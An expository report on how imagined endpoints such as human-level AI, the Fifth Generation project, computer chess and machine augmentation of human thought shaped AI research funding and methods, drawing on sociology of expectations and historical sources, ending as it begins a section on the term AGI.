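# How imagined endpoints such as artificial general intelligence shaped AI research and AI safety

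## What an imagined endpoint is and how it can steer research

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make computers do things that require intelligence when people do them. Since the 1950s, its researchers have worked towards machines that did not yet exist, including one with the full range of human intellect, an assistant that converses, and an agent that carries out long tasks by itself. Sociologists and historians of science study how these imagined endpoints affect research. An imagined endpoint may determine which projects get money and which dangers get attention, or it may be little more than a label for work that would have gone ahead without it.

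In Japan's Fifth Generation project, a goal shaped the design of hardware. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set out to strengthen the country's computer industry by building large computers for AI tasks, with many processors working in parallel. *Aim of the Project*, the project's outline, explains that future computers would process knowledge, and that the core of this processing would be logical inference over stores of facts. The project therefore adopted logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine derives the answers. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, Fuchi (1987), the project's research director, added that logic programming suited the processing of human language extremely well and that advanced translation systems would influence the form of future computers.

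Engineers then built machines based on this picture. They began with Personal Sequential Inference machines, made to run the logic programming language Prolog, and went on to a series of parallel machines, according to *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022). Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993) puts the investment between 1982 and 1992 at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. The project still aimed to build an inference machine, but it replaced Prolog with other languages to combine logic programming with parallel hardware. Prolog tries one rule after another and backs up when a rule fails, while the later languages commit to the first rule whose opening test succeeds.

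### What counts as an imagined endpoint

An imagined endpoint is an idea of a finished machine that does not yet exist but that researchers treat as the goal of their work. A robot in a novel becomes an imagined endpoint only when somebody starts working towards building it.

An imagined endpoint is easy to confuse with a forecast, a technical definition, a benchmark or hype. A forecast gives a date or a probability. A person can forecast a machine without trying to build it, or work towards one for decades without predicting a date. A technical definition gives conditions for deciding whether a machine qualifies, which many endpoints lack. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Researchers may use one as a stand-in for the endpoint, but a program can get the highest score and still be nothing like the machine they had in mind. Hype is a surge of attention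 and inflated promises, which Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon, in *Technology hypes*, connect with political debate and the attention economy of social media. An endpoint can last through several rises and collapses of hype.

The field's founding endpoint was human-level AI, a machine that can match people's intellectual abilities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, though definitions conflict. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans, or groups of them, at nearly everything. Other endpoints describe a role more than a level of ability. A conversational assistant is a helpful character that answers a user in dialogue, and an autonomous agent pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction.

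Several terms recur in this report. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write, answer questions and produce computer code. Reinforcement learning is a method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to earn more. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. AI safety is the research community that focuses on advanced systems that misbehave or that people misuse. AI ethics is a neighbouring community that focuses on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination. The two communities' subjects overlap more than a reader might expect from their names.

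### Two tools from sociology

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who work in science and technology studies, developed the idea of the sociotechnical imaginary. In the 2015 book *Dreamscapes of Modernity*, Jasanoff defined these imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that rest on shared ideas of a social order that science and technology can bring about (quoted in BSLS's 2017 review of the book). The definition excludes a vision that one laboratory keeps to itself and a future that people expect but do not want.

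The standard example is nuclear power. *Containing the Atom* (Jasanoff and Kim, 2009) compares the United States and South Korea, which had both long tied the technology to nationhood. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control and needed containment. In South Korea the ruling idea was "atoms for development", which the state built into its scientific and political practice. The two countries then responded very differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The comparison is useful because they had different visions for broadly the same technology.

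Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling argued in *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, an earlier proposal for a study of the United States, South Korea and Germany, that imaginaries describe attainable futures and prescribe which ones people ought to attain. They added that imaginaries can shape designs and direct public spending. One of their examples was the South Korean stem-cell scientist Hwang Woo-Suk. After investigators exposed his fabricated results, nearly 70 percent of South Koreans in one poll still wanted to give his team a second chance if it had the "indigenous technology" for cloning embryos. On their reading, national ambition had changed how people weighed the evidence of fraud.

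An imagined endpoint is a goal centred on a machine, which makes it narrower than an imaginary. The Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* describes imaginaries as less explicit and less goal-directed than a policy agenda. Often the machine is central to a larger vision of society. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, finds such a vision in two 2024 essays by the heads of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. In Barkett's close reading, both essays prophesy while disclaiming prophecy, and both make the author's company central to the future without presenting it as a business. Barkett's larger claim is that the essays omit futures in which AI develops at another pace or under other institutions, rather than arguing against them. That may well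 be right about the essays, but Barkett grants that the method cannot show how readers responded. Nor does it provide evidence of what either company built as a result.

The sociology of expectations studies promises at a level closer to the laboratory. Its central mechanism, described by the Dutch scholar Harro van Lente in *Promising technology* (1993), is that people convert promises into requirements. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) sets out the steps. Someone makes a vague promise about a possible world. Others list the specific functions the technology would need for the promise to come true. Those functions justify a protected space, meaning funding and a project, and the results feed the next round of promises. As the cycle repeats, the gap between promise and technology may shrink, though it does not always.

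Suppose a laboratory promises a robot companion for the elderly. A funder reasons that a companion must be able to hold a conversation, so it requires speech in its call for proposals. A team whose robot fetches medicine well but doesn't speak now falls short of a requirement that did not exist before the promise.

Expectations can also help to make themselves true. According to Barkett's summary of *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), promising a technology attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which make success more likely. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, think this effect matters most before a product reaches the market, when nobody has yet shown its practical value. Joly and Le Renard (2021), in *The past futures of techno-scientific promises*, argue that a promise makes a technology look necessary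 or highly desirable and coordinates the people who sign up to it, creating a path that development follows.

### What AI researchers reported about promises

The fullest test of these ideas on AI researchers is Galanos's (2023) Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*. Galanos studied documents from two periods of excitement, 1960–1975 and 1980–1990, and from the quieter years between them, and interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain between 2017 and 2019. The interviewees appear under pseudonyms.

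One of them, "Dalia Virtualia", works on robotics and virtual environments and described a case that fits van Lente's mechanism almost exactly. A psychologist colleague wanted to use a small desktop robot with autistic children, in a project that was not about speech. Virtualia's group warned him not to promise speech recognition, because the software of the time could not cope with children's voices. But in an internal selection round, the reviewers, who were social scientists, would not let him through unless he promised speech interaction.

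Others described milder pressure. A construction engineer said that reviewers would turn down a proposal for "traditional machine learning" because it did not mention AI. A veteran of British AI research in the 1980s defended the founders' bold predictions as "motivational statements", meant to make listeners want to join in, and thought it unfair to judge them as forecasts. Galanos concluded that overpromising helps researchers win grants, and that funders reward promises more than outcomes. Unlike van Lente, Galanos found that in much of British AI funding a promise led only to further promises, not to requirements that anyone later checked.

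Much of the thesis is also evidence against the idea that grand endpoints direct the field. One interviewee, Virtualia, said, "I don't think most of us have a vision for AI", and described the aim as something useful and incremental. Another saw the changing names as a way to sell the same algorithms. The archives suggest that sponsors pulled AI away from its founding goal. Galanos traces today's practical, statistical style of research partly to the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which tied American defence research money to military uses, and to the Lighthill report of 1973, a critical British review of AI. Investors wanted industrial and military benefits and cared little about artificial brains. Galanos even calls human-level intelligence a card that researchers play to get funding for small improvements.

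Galanos's thesis is good evidence that imagined machines shape grant applications, but weaker evidence that they shape the laboratory work done once a grant is awarded. The sample leans towards academics, many of them at one robotics centre, and Galanos inferred the views of companies and governments from published material and from what the academics said. The interviews also predate the commercial boom in language models.

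### Channels of influence

Of the ways an imagined endpoint can steer research, funding has the most evidence. The endpoint can influence funding before anyone applies. One of Galanos's interviewees described advisers who help a research council word a call for proposals and then win money under that wording. Whoever supplies the idea of the desired machine at that stage rules out some applicants.

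Imagined endpoints recruit researchers by appealing to their hopes. Galanos retells how Geoffrey Hinton, later famous for neural networks (programs loosely modelled on brain cells), took a post at Carnegie Mellon in 1981, said he was not doing it for the money, and later found that he earned about a third less than his colleagues. A goal that matters more to people than money changes who works in a field and what they are willing to work on, but this one story doesn't show whether Hinton was motivated by devotion to a distant machine or by ordinary curiosity.

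An imagined endpoint shapes daily research through benchmarks, which determine what counts as progress. Correa da Silva (2025), in *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes AI as a science, in which researchers check their models against living intelligence, from AI as a technology, in which engineers ask only whether a tool solves the problem efficiently. The same program can therefore succeed under one aim and fail under the other.

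In product plans, the imagined endpoint includes the user. Borup and Konrad use the word "script" for the roles that a vision assigns to the people in it. A company that imagines a conversational assistant also imagines someone who asks and waits for a reply, so it will put engineers to work on dialogue before it considers a tool that people control by hand.

The influence of an imagined endpoint is easier to see in contracts and safety policies, because someone has to describe the imagined AI in writing. Business partners may tie payments or rights to the arrival of a certain kind of AI, and must then agree on what would count as its arrival. A developer's safety policy may require stricter precautions once an AI has a particular ability. Staff then build tests for that ability, and may not test for dangers that don't depend on it.

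### Narrowing and distortion

Critics say that imagined endpoints narrow research and distort it, two complaints that need different evidence. An endpoint narrows research if researchers study fewer kinds of problem than they would have without it. It distorts research if the way they divide their effort among problems is not justified by how likely and how severe those problems are.

Suppose ten researchers work on the safety of household robots and know of four problems: falls on stairs, leaked recordings, battery fires and robots that resist being switched off. Their field then adopts the picture of a robot with a will of its own. If nobody studies battery fires as a result, the field has narrowed. If every problem keeps at least one researcher, but seven of the ten work on robots that resist being switched off when likelihood and severity would justify three, the field is distorted but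 not narrowed. A field can also narrow without distortion, as when it drops a trivial problem and loses nothing by it.

Narrowing is easier to document than distortion because one can count topics, though one also needs a credible account of what people would otherwise have studied. To show distortion, one must estimate how likely and how bad each problem is, and for machines that do not exist yet, that estimate is often what people disagree about.

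### Showing that an endpoint caused a choice

A research choice may fit a goal because something else caused both, or because someone added the goal later to justify the choice. The usual alternative explanations are money, available hardware and ease of measurement. A convincing case that the endpoint influenced the choice needs evidence that researchers knew of real alternatives at the time, a document that gives the endpoint as the reason for rejecting them, and a comparison group that had similar means but a different goal and chose differently.

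Grant applications are weak evidence, given what Galanos's interviewees said about writing them. Private letters, minutes and memos written before the decision are better. Comparison is even harder, because Galanos found it nearly impossible to separate promises, concepts and motives in AI, and noted that nobody can observe what unsuccessful applicants would have done with the money.

The Fifth Generation project meets part of this standard. An alternative existed, since companies elsewhere were already building machines for Lisp, another language common in AI. The Japanese goal therefore doesn't explain the idea of building hardware for a single AI language, but it might explain the choice of logic programming. *Aim of the Project* gives the endpoint as the reason for that choice, but it was written after the work had begun. A rival explanation comes from *A historical perspective on developing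 foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009), which says that critics had accused Japan of copying the United States, that MITI wanted to leapfrog American industry, and that logic programming appealed partly because most of its development had taken place outside the United States. Enthusiasts for logic programming also had a strong influence on the project.

National rivalry can explain why Japan avoided the option Americans favoured, but it does less to explain why Japan chose an inference machine instead. Japan's picture of future knowledge processing probably also influenced that choice. Comparing Japan with a country that had similar resources but a different picture would help to test this. However, the Japanese project spurred similar programmes around the world, so the most obvious countries to compare were soon reacting to Japan's goal.

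## Human-level AI and the choice of chess

Unlike Japan's Fifth Generation project, AI's founding goal allows a comparison between researchers who had different goals but similar computers and some of the same funders. In the 1950s and 1960s, some wanted a machine that could match the human intellect, while others wanted machines that would help people think. Chess became the best-known problem of the first group, and one of the field's founders later complained about what they had done with it.

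### The founding goal

The British mathematician Alan Turing considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he replaced it with an imitation game, now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in another room and tries to tell which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling them apart correctly after five minutes.

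A machine does well in the imitation game by resembling a person, which isn't the same as being capable. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the player pauses for about 30 seconds over the sum of two five-digit numbers and then gives an answer that is wrong by 100. Turing acknowledged that a machine might lose the game because it did something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called this objection very strong, but thought it need not trouble anyone if a machine did manage to play well.

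Turing ends the paper with the broader hope that machines will eventually compete with people "in all purely intellectual fields", and he considers where to start. Many people, he wrote, favoured a very abstract activity such as chess. Another option was to give a machine the best sense organs money could buy and teach it to understand and speak English, as one teaches a child. Turing did not know which was right and thought researchers should try both, so an alternative to chess was in print from the beginning.

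The name "artificial intelligence" came into use with *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories proposed that ten men work together for two months. They started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Their seven topics did not include chess: programming computers to use their full capacity, language, networks of artificial neurons, the theory of how large a calculation must be, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity. Under the size of calculations, the proposal notes that one can solve a well-defined problem by trying all possible answers in order, but dismisses this method as inefficient. Chess programmers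 later came surprisingly close to using it.

McCarthy's *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) makes modest claims about what the summer achieved. Most participants came for short periods and continued their earlier work. McCarthy thought the lasting effect was to put the long-term goal into the field's name. When he and Minsky asked Jerry Wiesner at MIT for an AI laboratory in 1958, Wiesner was enthusiastic rather than baffled. McCarthy had chosen the name himself and was writing thirty years later, so his account deserves some caution. The paper also reports that only two teams brought results from working programs. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic, and Arthur Samuel of IBM had one that learned checkers. Minsky suggested proving theorems in geometry, and by 1959 an IBM team had a program that did so.

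### Why chess

Ensmenger (2011), *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, is the fullest history of how chess nevertheless became the symbol of AI. *Drosophila* is the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their early work. Alexander Kronrod, a Soviet mathematician, made the comparison to justify using a physics institute's expensive computer to play chess. He eventually lost his post because the physicists complained.

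People had long regarded chess as the highest form of intellectual activity. In the late eighteenth century, crowds came to see the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess automaton that hid a human player. Simon called chess "the intellectual game par excellence" and argued that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. Turing and Shannon were amateur players, and by the 1960s employers were looking for chess players to train as programmers. The Computer History Museum traces the outlook of AI's founders to a Western philosophical tradition that ranks logic and problem-solving above bodily, emotional and social skill. On that view, a machine that plays chess has begun to reproduce the important part of the mind, unlike a machine that can find its way across a room.

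Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, gave four reasons for choosing chess. Its moves and goal are sharply defined. It is neither trivial nor too difficult to solve satisfactorily. Its discrete structure suits a digital computer. Finally, people generally think that playing chess well requires thinking, so a machine that did it would force them either to accept that machines can think or to narrow their idea of thinking. Shannon admitted that chess was perhaps of no practical importance, but hoped that work on it would help solve other problems, such as translating languages, making logical deductions, routing telephone calls and orchestrating melodies.

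Most of these reasons would also have supported checkers or Go. Chess stood out for its reputation for requiring thought, which made it attractive to people who imagined a human-level machine. Ensmenger gives more weight to practical advantages. Chess had a standard notation, a large literature of analysed games, numerical ratings for players and a calendar of tournaments. But Shannon first presented the paper in March 1949, some fifteen years before the first computer chess tournaments and before the US Chess Federation adopted the Elo rating system in the 1960s. Computer tournaments and Elo ratings therefore can't explain why programmers first chose chess, though they can explain why programmers stayed with it. The notation and the literature did exist in 1949, and Shannon took the values of the pieces from that literature, so convenience also had some part in the choice.

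### How a program searches

A chess program needs a way to score positions. Shannon's rough formula counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with 200 for the king so that losing it outweighs everything else. It adds a little for mobility and deducts a little for badly placed pawns. It then subtracts Black's total from White's, so a positive score favours White.

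The program then looks ahead, assuming that each side plays its best. White picks the move that leaves it with the highest score after Black has chosen the reply that lowers the score most. Because the calculation alternates between minimum and maximum, programmers call it minimax. In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with +1, −7 and −6. The individual scores below are made up to give those results.

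| White's move | Scores after Black's three possible replies | Score after Black's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +1, +6 | +1 |
| B | −7, +3, +5 | −7 |
| C | +2, −6, +8 | −6 |

Move C might lead to +8, the highest score in the table, but only if Black blunders. White should play A, which guarantees +1.

Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Suppose the program scores all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees White at least +1. Black's first reply to B gives −7. Black can therefore hold White to −7 or lower after B, so B cannot beat A, and the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C gives +2, so C could still be better than A, but the second gives −6 and rules C out. The program skips the last reply. It has scored six positions instead of nine, and no value in the three skipped positions could have changed the choice.

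The saving depends on the order in which the program considers moves. If it looks at B first, then C, then A, it has to score all nine positions, since each move turns out better than the one before. In the best case, with *b* moves available at every turn and an even number *d* of turns, it scores 2*b*^(*d*/2) − 1 positions instead of *b*^*d*. For three White moves and three Black ones, with 30 options each time, that is 53,999 instead of 729 million. No real program orders its moves perfectly, because it would have to know the best moves already, but a good guess still greatly reduces the number of positions it has to score.

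Shannon estimated that a complete analysis of chess from the opening position involves about 10^120 lines of play, far too many to examine. A program must therefore stop somewhere, and Shannon described two types. Type A examines every move to a fixed depth, while Type B examines only promising moves and follows them until the position is quiet, with no exchange of pieces half finished. For Type B, Shannon sketched one function to test for quiet positions and another to rank moves, so that the program would always look into checks and captures. Both types use minimax to work back from the scores of the positions where the search stops.

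Shannon expected Type A to be slow and weak. At a millionth of a second per position, which he thought very optimistic, looking three moves ahead for each side would take more than 16 minutes. He contrasted this with an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, in which a chess master thought aloud while choosing a move and considered 44 positions.

### How the brute-force programs won

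Programmers tried selective (Type B) methods first, but brute-force (Type A) methods won out. Alex Bernstein of IBM wrote a selective program in the late 1950s. Newell, Shaw and Simon, who used an early form of alpha-beta pruning in 1958, insisted that a program should make good moves for the right reasons, because they valued chess as a way to simulate human thought. Several other people came up with alpha-beta independently, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*. Accounts agree on the outcome but differ on when the change happened. Ensmenger writes that brute force dominated competitions by the end of the 1960s, while the same wiki's *Claude Shannon* describes Type B as the more popular approach until the 1970s. Nearly everyone gave up on Type B after Chess 4.0, a brute-force program with alpha-beta pruning, won the Association for Computing Machinery's championship in the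 early 1970s.

The goal of human-level AI does not explain this, because the people most devoted to that goal had wanted something else. Ensmenger's own material points to three other causes.

Tournaments favored programs that examined every move over programs that examined only some. A selective program sometimes discards a good move without examining it, and one such mistake can lose a game, whereas a program that examines every move avoids this mistake as far ahead as it searches. Prizes strengthened the incentive to search this way, above all the Fredkin Prize of 1980, which offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion.

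Faster hardware improved brute-force search without requiring new ideas. Ensmenger describes the improvement as linear, which is true of the number of positions examined but not of the depth. With 30 options per turn and no pruning, a computer must be 30 times faster to search one turn further. Computers did become 30 times faster, and later 30 times faster again. Brute force also suited small machines. Peter Jennings's 1976 program Microchess fitted into 1,024 bytes of memory.

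Chess notation and ratings made progress easy to see. Programmers could feed in recorded games, change one part of a program and measure the result. An article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's even proposed chess ratings as a general measure of how far AI still was from its objectives. After the Lighthill report of 1973 had damaged the field's reputation, a number that rose every year was useful, and researchers in language or deduction had no comparable measure.

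The founders never agreed that a chess program should copy human thought. Newell and Simon wanted a model of the mind, but Shannon preferred Type B because it wasted less computing time. He denied wanting to design the strategy "in our own image", and thought that a computer, being fast and accurate but poor at analysis, should rely more on crude calculation than people do. His paper also weakens the idea that researchers dropped a shared plan when they turned to brute force.

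The idea of a machine that could rival humans did have some influence on the tournaments themselves. Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and the Fredkin Prize offered money for the same achievement. So much effort would probably not have gone into beating one man if nobody had seen him as representing the human intellect.

### Deep Blue and McCarthy's complaint

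Garry Kasparov easily beat Deep Thought, a forerunner of IBM's Deep Blue, in a two-game match in 1989, and the team then spent seven years preparing for the next match (Schaeffer and Plaat, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, 1997). Kasparov won again in 1996. Deep Blue beat him in a six-game match in May 1997, and he resigned the last game after 19 moves. Deep Blue had 480 chips designed for chess and examined about 200 million positions per second. IBM dismantled the machine soon after the 1997 match.

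Shannon had said that success in computer chess would force people either to admit mechanised thinking or to restrict their concept of thinking. Many chose the second. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said in 1996 that he used to think chess required thought but now realised it didn't. He said that one could bypass deep thinking in chess, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings.

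McCarthy was disappointed for a different reason. In *AI as Sport* (1997), he compared computer chess to what genetics would have become if geneticists since 1910 had concentrated on breeding racing fruit flies: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies." He listed three things human players do that programs no longer did or had never done. People consider only promising moves. They reject a move because it resembles one that failed in a similar position, an idea that an early Soviet program had used. They also analyze parts of the board separately and then consider how the parts affect one another. He thought that on a board 8 squares by 32, people would play almost as well as before, but programs would be unable to search deeply.

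McCarthy (1989) gave a more concrete example in an earlier talk, *The Fruitfly on the Fly*. He discussed an endgame that the computer scientist Hans Berliner had used in 1974 to show that programs needed a global strategy. White's king has to walk around a wall of pawns and capture one of them from the far side. A person sees that Black's king must stay within eight squares to stop another white pawn from becoming a queen, and that it doesn't matter where it goes within them, so there is no need to calculate Black's individual moves. McCarthy gave the position to several programs at the 1989 world computer championship, and all of them found the right move by brute force within 20 seconds. The position no longer distinguished programs from people, although nobody had learned how to program the global strategy.

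As a remedy, McCarthy proposed tournaments with severe limits on computing, perhaps one second per move on identical machines. This would have kept the game, the notation and the competition, and changed only the skills needed to win.

Some people used chess to study intelligence without aiming at tournaments. In 1968 Barbara Huberman, later known as Barbara Liskov, wrote a program for simple endgames. Instead of giving each position a score, it compared pairs of positions and looked for a move that would lead to a better one whatever the opponent did. McCarthy names Donald Michie, Ivan Bratko and others who also studied intelligence through chess, and complains that a history of tournament chess left them out. These researchers shared the tournament programmers' general picture of intelligent machines, but they measured success differently and worked on different methods. The comparison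 is imperfect because endgames are easier than whole games, but it supports the view that tournaments, more than the choice of chess, led to brute-force methods.

### Did chess distract the field?

Ensmenger makes a broader claim than McCarthy, drawing on Robert Kohler's history of fruit-fly genetics. Flies breed quickly and do well in laboratories, and geneticists who worked with them concentrated on how traits pass from parents to offspring and neglected embryology, the study of how an egg becomes an animal. Ensmenger argues that chess and brute-force search similarly overshadowed other problems and techniques in AI, and distracted researchers from more general and theoretically productive work. Chess compares poorly with fruit flies, because research on flies produced a theory of heredity. Fly research also took a new direction when geneticists brought wild flies into the laboratory to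 study populations, and in Ensmenger's judgement computer chess never did anything similar.

The evidence that research narrowed is good for computer chess but much weaker for AI as a whole. Chess programmers tried some alternatives and dropped them, and several participants said so at the time. For AI as a whole, Ensmenger points to hundreds of papers, thousands of programs and a 1973 article by Simon and William Chase that had been cited more than 981 times. These figures show that chess was prominent, but not what share of the field's people or money went to it, or whether anyone left language or robotics for chess. Ensmenger also contrasts minimax with expert systems, which reason from rules about a subject such as medicine and were flourishing in the same decades.

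McCarthy's talks suggest that chess was rather marginal. In 1989 he divided the computer chess community into sportsmen and businessmen, neither of them much interested in publishing. Computer scientists had urged him to leave this backwater for something practical. In the 1970s he explained to a manager at DARPA, the American defence research agency, how a student's chess program contributed to the recognition of complex patterns. The manager accepted the point but asked that the student not acknowledge DARPA's support. If sponsors were embarrassed to fund chess, it is unlikely to have crowded out other topics. McCarthy had his own grievances about funding, but they also support the view that chess was marginal.

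Defenders of computer chess can reply that its search methods proved useful elsewhere. One such method, iterative deepening, searches one step ahead, then two, then three, until time runs out. Chess programs already used it when Richard Korf (1985), in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening*, combined it with an estimate of the remaining distance to the goal. The resulting algorithm found the shortest solutions to randomly scrambled versions of the Fifteen Puzzle, a sliding-tile game. No other known algorithm could then do this with practical resources.

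AlphaZero, from the company DeepMind, is the more ambitious example. Silver, Hubert and colleagues described it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018). AlphaZero began with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Like Shannon's imagined machine, it looks ahead through a tree of moves, estimates the value of positions and uses those estimates to choose its move. In chess it beat Stockfish, then the leading conventional program. AlphaZero looks very much like the second act that Ensmenger said in 2011 had never come.

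AlphaZero complicates the defence, though, because it did not use alpha-beta search. It used Monte Carlo tree search, a selective method developed largely for Go, which has too many possible moves for brute force. A neural network guided the search towards promising moves. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. In Shannon's terms, it was a Type B program. McCarthy was right that harder games would require selection, but wrong that dividing the board into parts was absolutely necessary for Go. AlphaZero mastered Go without a separate step for doing so.

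Brute force closed off some interesting work on human-like planning, but it probably did little to delay the methods that eventually replaced it, such as AlphaZero's. Type B programs whose rules people wrote by hand kept missing good moves, and nobody in 1975 could have trained a network like AlphaZero's. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors just to generate the practice games.

### Machines to help people think

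In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider instead described a partnership in which people set goals, form hypotheses and judge results while computers do the routine work in between. In 1957 he had recorded how he spent his working hours. He found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's data into comparable form. In one case he calculated for several hours and then needed only a few seconds to see the answer. He admitted that one subject was an inadequate sample.

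Licklider based his view of what engineers should build on this diagnosis. Computers of the time were too fast and too expensive for one person to use alone, so they would have to divide their time among many users. Users would need better displays and ways of entering information, memory that they could search quickly, and computer languages closer to their own. Licklider thought that in 10 or 15 years there might be "thinking centers" that combined a library with computing, linked to one another in a network.

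Licklider shared AI researchers' forecast that machines would one day outdo the human brain in most of its functions. He conceded this partly to avoid an argument with AI enthusiasts, and cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would be doing militarily significant thinking by themselves by 1980. He still chose to work on a partnership between people and computers for the interim, which he said might last 10 years or 500.

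Douglas Engelbart, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), built a programme around the human user. Engelbart's (1962) *Augmenting Human Intellect* was a report to the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, which shared the cost of the study with SRI (Doug Engelbart Institute, *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'*). Engelbart (1963) described the aim in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. Progress would mean that people understood problems faster or better, or solved ones they could not solve before, and it did not require a machine to pass for a person or beat one.

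ARPA, as DARPA was then called, funded work toward both goals. Licklider took charge of its computing office in 1962, and the office went on to fund AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford as well as Engelbart's group at SRI. SRI also had an AI group, which ARPA paid to build a mobile robot called Shakey. In the 1960s, these two SRI groups had the same main sponsor and computers of the same generation.

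Shakey's builders wanted a machine that could decide for itself how to get from one room to another. They produced A*, which programmers still use to find the shortest route, and STRIPS, a program that plans a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Engelbart's group produced the mouse, on-screen editing and working links between documents, and showed them all in a 90-minute public demonstration in 1968. Researchers at Xerox later developed many of these ideas further. Shakey's builders had no obvious need for a mouse, and Engelbart had no obvious need for STRIPS.

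This is better evidence that a goal shaped research than anything in the history of chess, though people who cared about office work or robots may have picked the goal that suited them. Some inventions served both sides. Time-sharing, which let many people use one computer at once, was on Licklider's list. McCarthy was campaigning for it at MIT in 1959 because AI programmers also wanted to work at a computer directly. His programming language Lisp also grew out of AI work and proved useful for much else.

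Chess later also became a small test of human-machine partnership. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalled asking what would happen if people and machines played as partners instead of opponents. He hoped to combine the strengths of both and reach the highest level of chess ever played. For some years, such teams beat computers playing alone. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Licklider expected the period of human-machine partnership to end in roughly this way.

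### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that too many people have taken imitation of humans as the aim of AI since Turing proposed his test. A machine that does what a worker does can replace that worker and reduce their bargaining power, while a machine that lets a worker do something new makes the worker more valuable. Owners of the machines gain either way, but when machines replace workers, the owners no longer need the workers' cooperation, and people who lose economic power tend to lose political power too. Brynjolfsson calls this a trap because those people are then badly placed to change the arrangement.

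Brynjolfsson also argues that imitating humans limits how much technology can raise living standards. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated every job that existed then, the Greeks would have had pottery and woven tunics without labour, but no vaccines. Most of the gain in living standards since then has come from doing things that nobody could do before. He accepts that automation brings real benefits, but thinks engineers, managers and lawmakers all have excessive reasons to prefer it. One of his examples is that American taxes fall more heavily on labour than on capital.

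Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb (2023), also economists, object in *The Turing Transformation* that automating one worker's task often augments other workers. London's taxi drivers used to spend years memorising the city's streets. Navigation software replaced that skill, as Brynjolfsson fears, but it also allowed many people who had never learned the streets to earn a living by driving. An engineer who sets out to match a human ability may therefore help more workers than are harmed, and the engineer's intention is a poor guide to who will gain.

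The objection is convincing for a machine that takes over one part of a job, because somebody must still do the rest. But if the car also drives itself, the newcomers lose their livelihoods along with the old drivers. The objection is weaker against Turing's stated goal of a machine that competes with people in every intellectual field, because such a machine would leave few tasks for anyone to move into.

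## Where the goal of artificial general intelligence came from and what it led to

By the 1990s, few AI researchers openly pursued the founding goal of human-level AI. Researchers had twice promised far more than they delivered, and the field recovered by working on separate problems, such as speech recognition, whose solutions customers would pay for. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Ben Goertzel, one of the few who still wanted to build general AI, recalls that anybody who talked about building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase".

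### The name

Mark Gubrud, a physicist in Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and could replace a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation. He was writing about the risks of such systems, before anyone had used the phrase to describe a goal. AI researchers overlooked the article for years.

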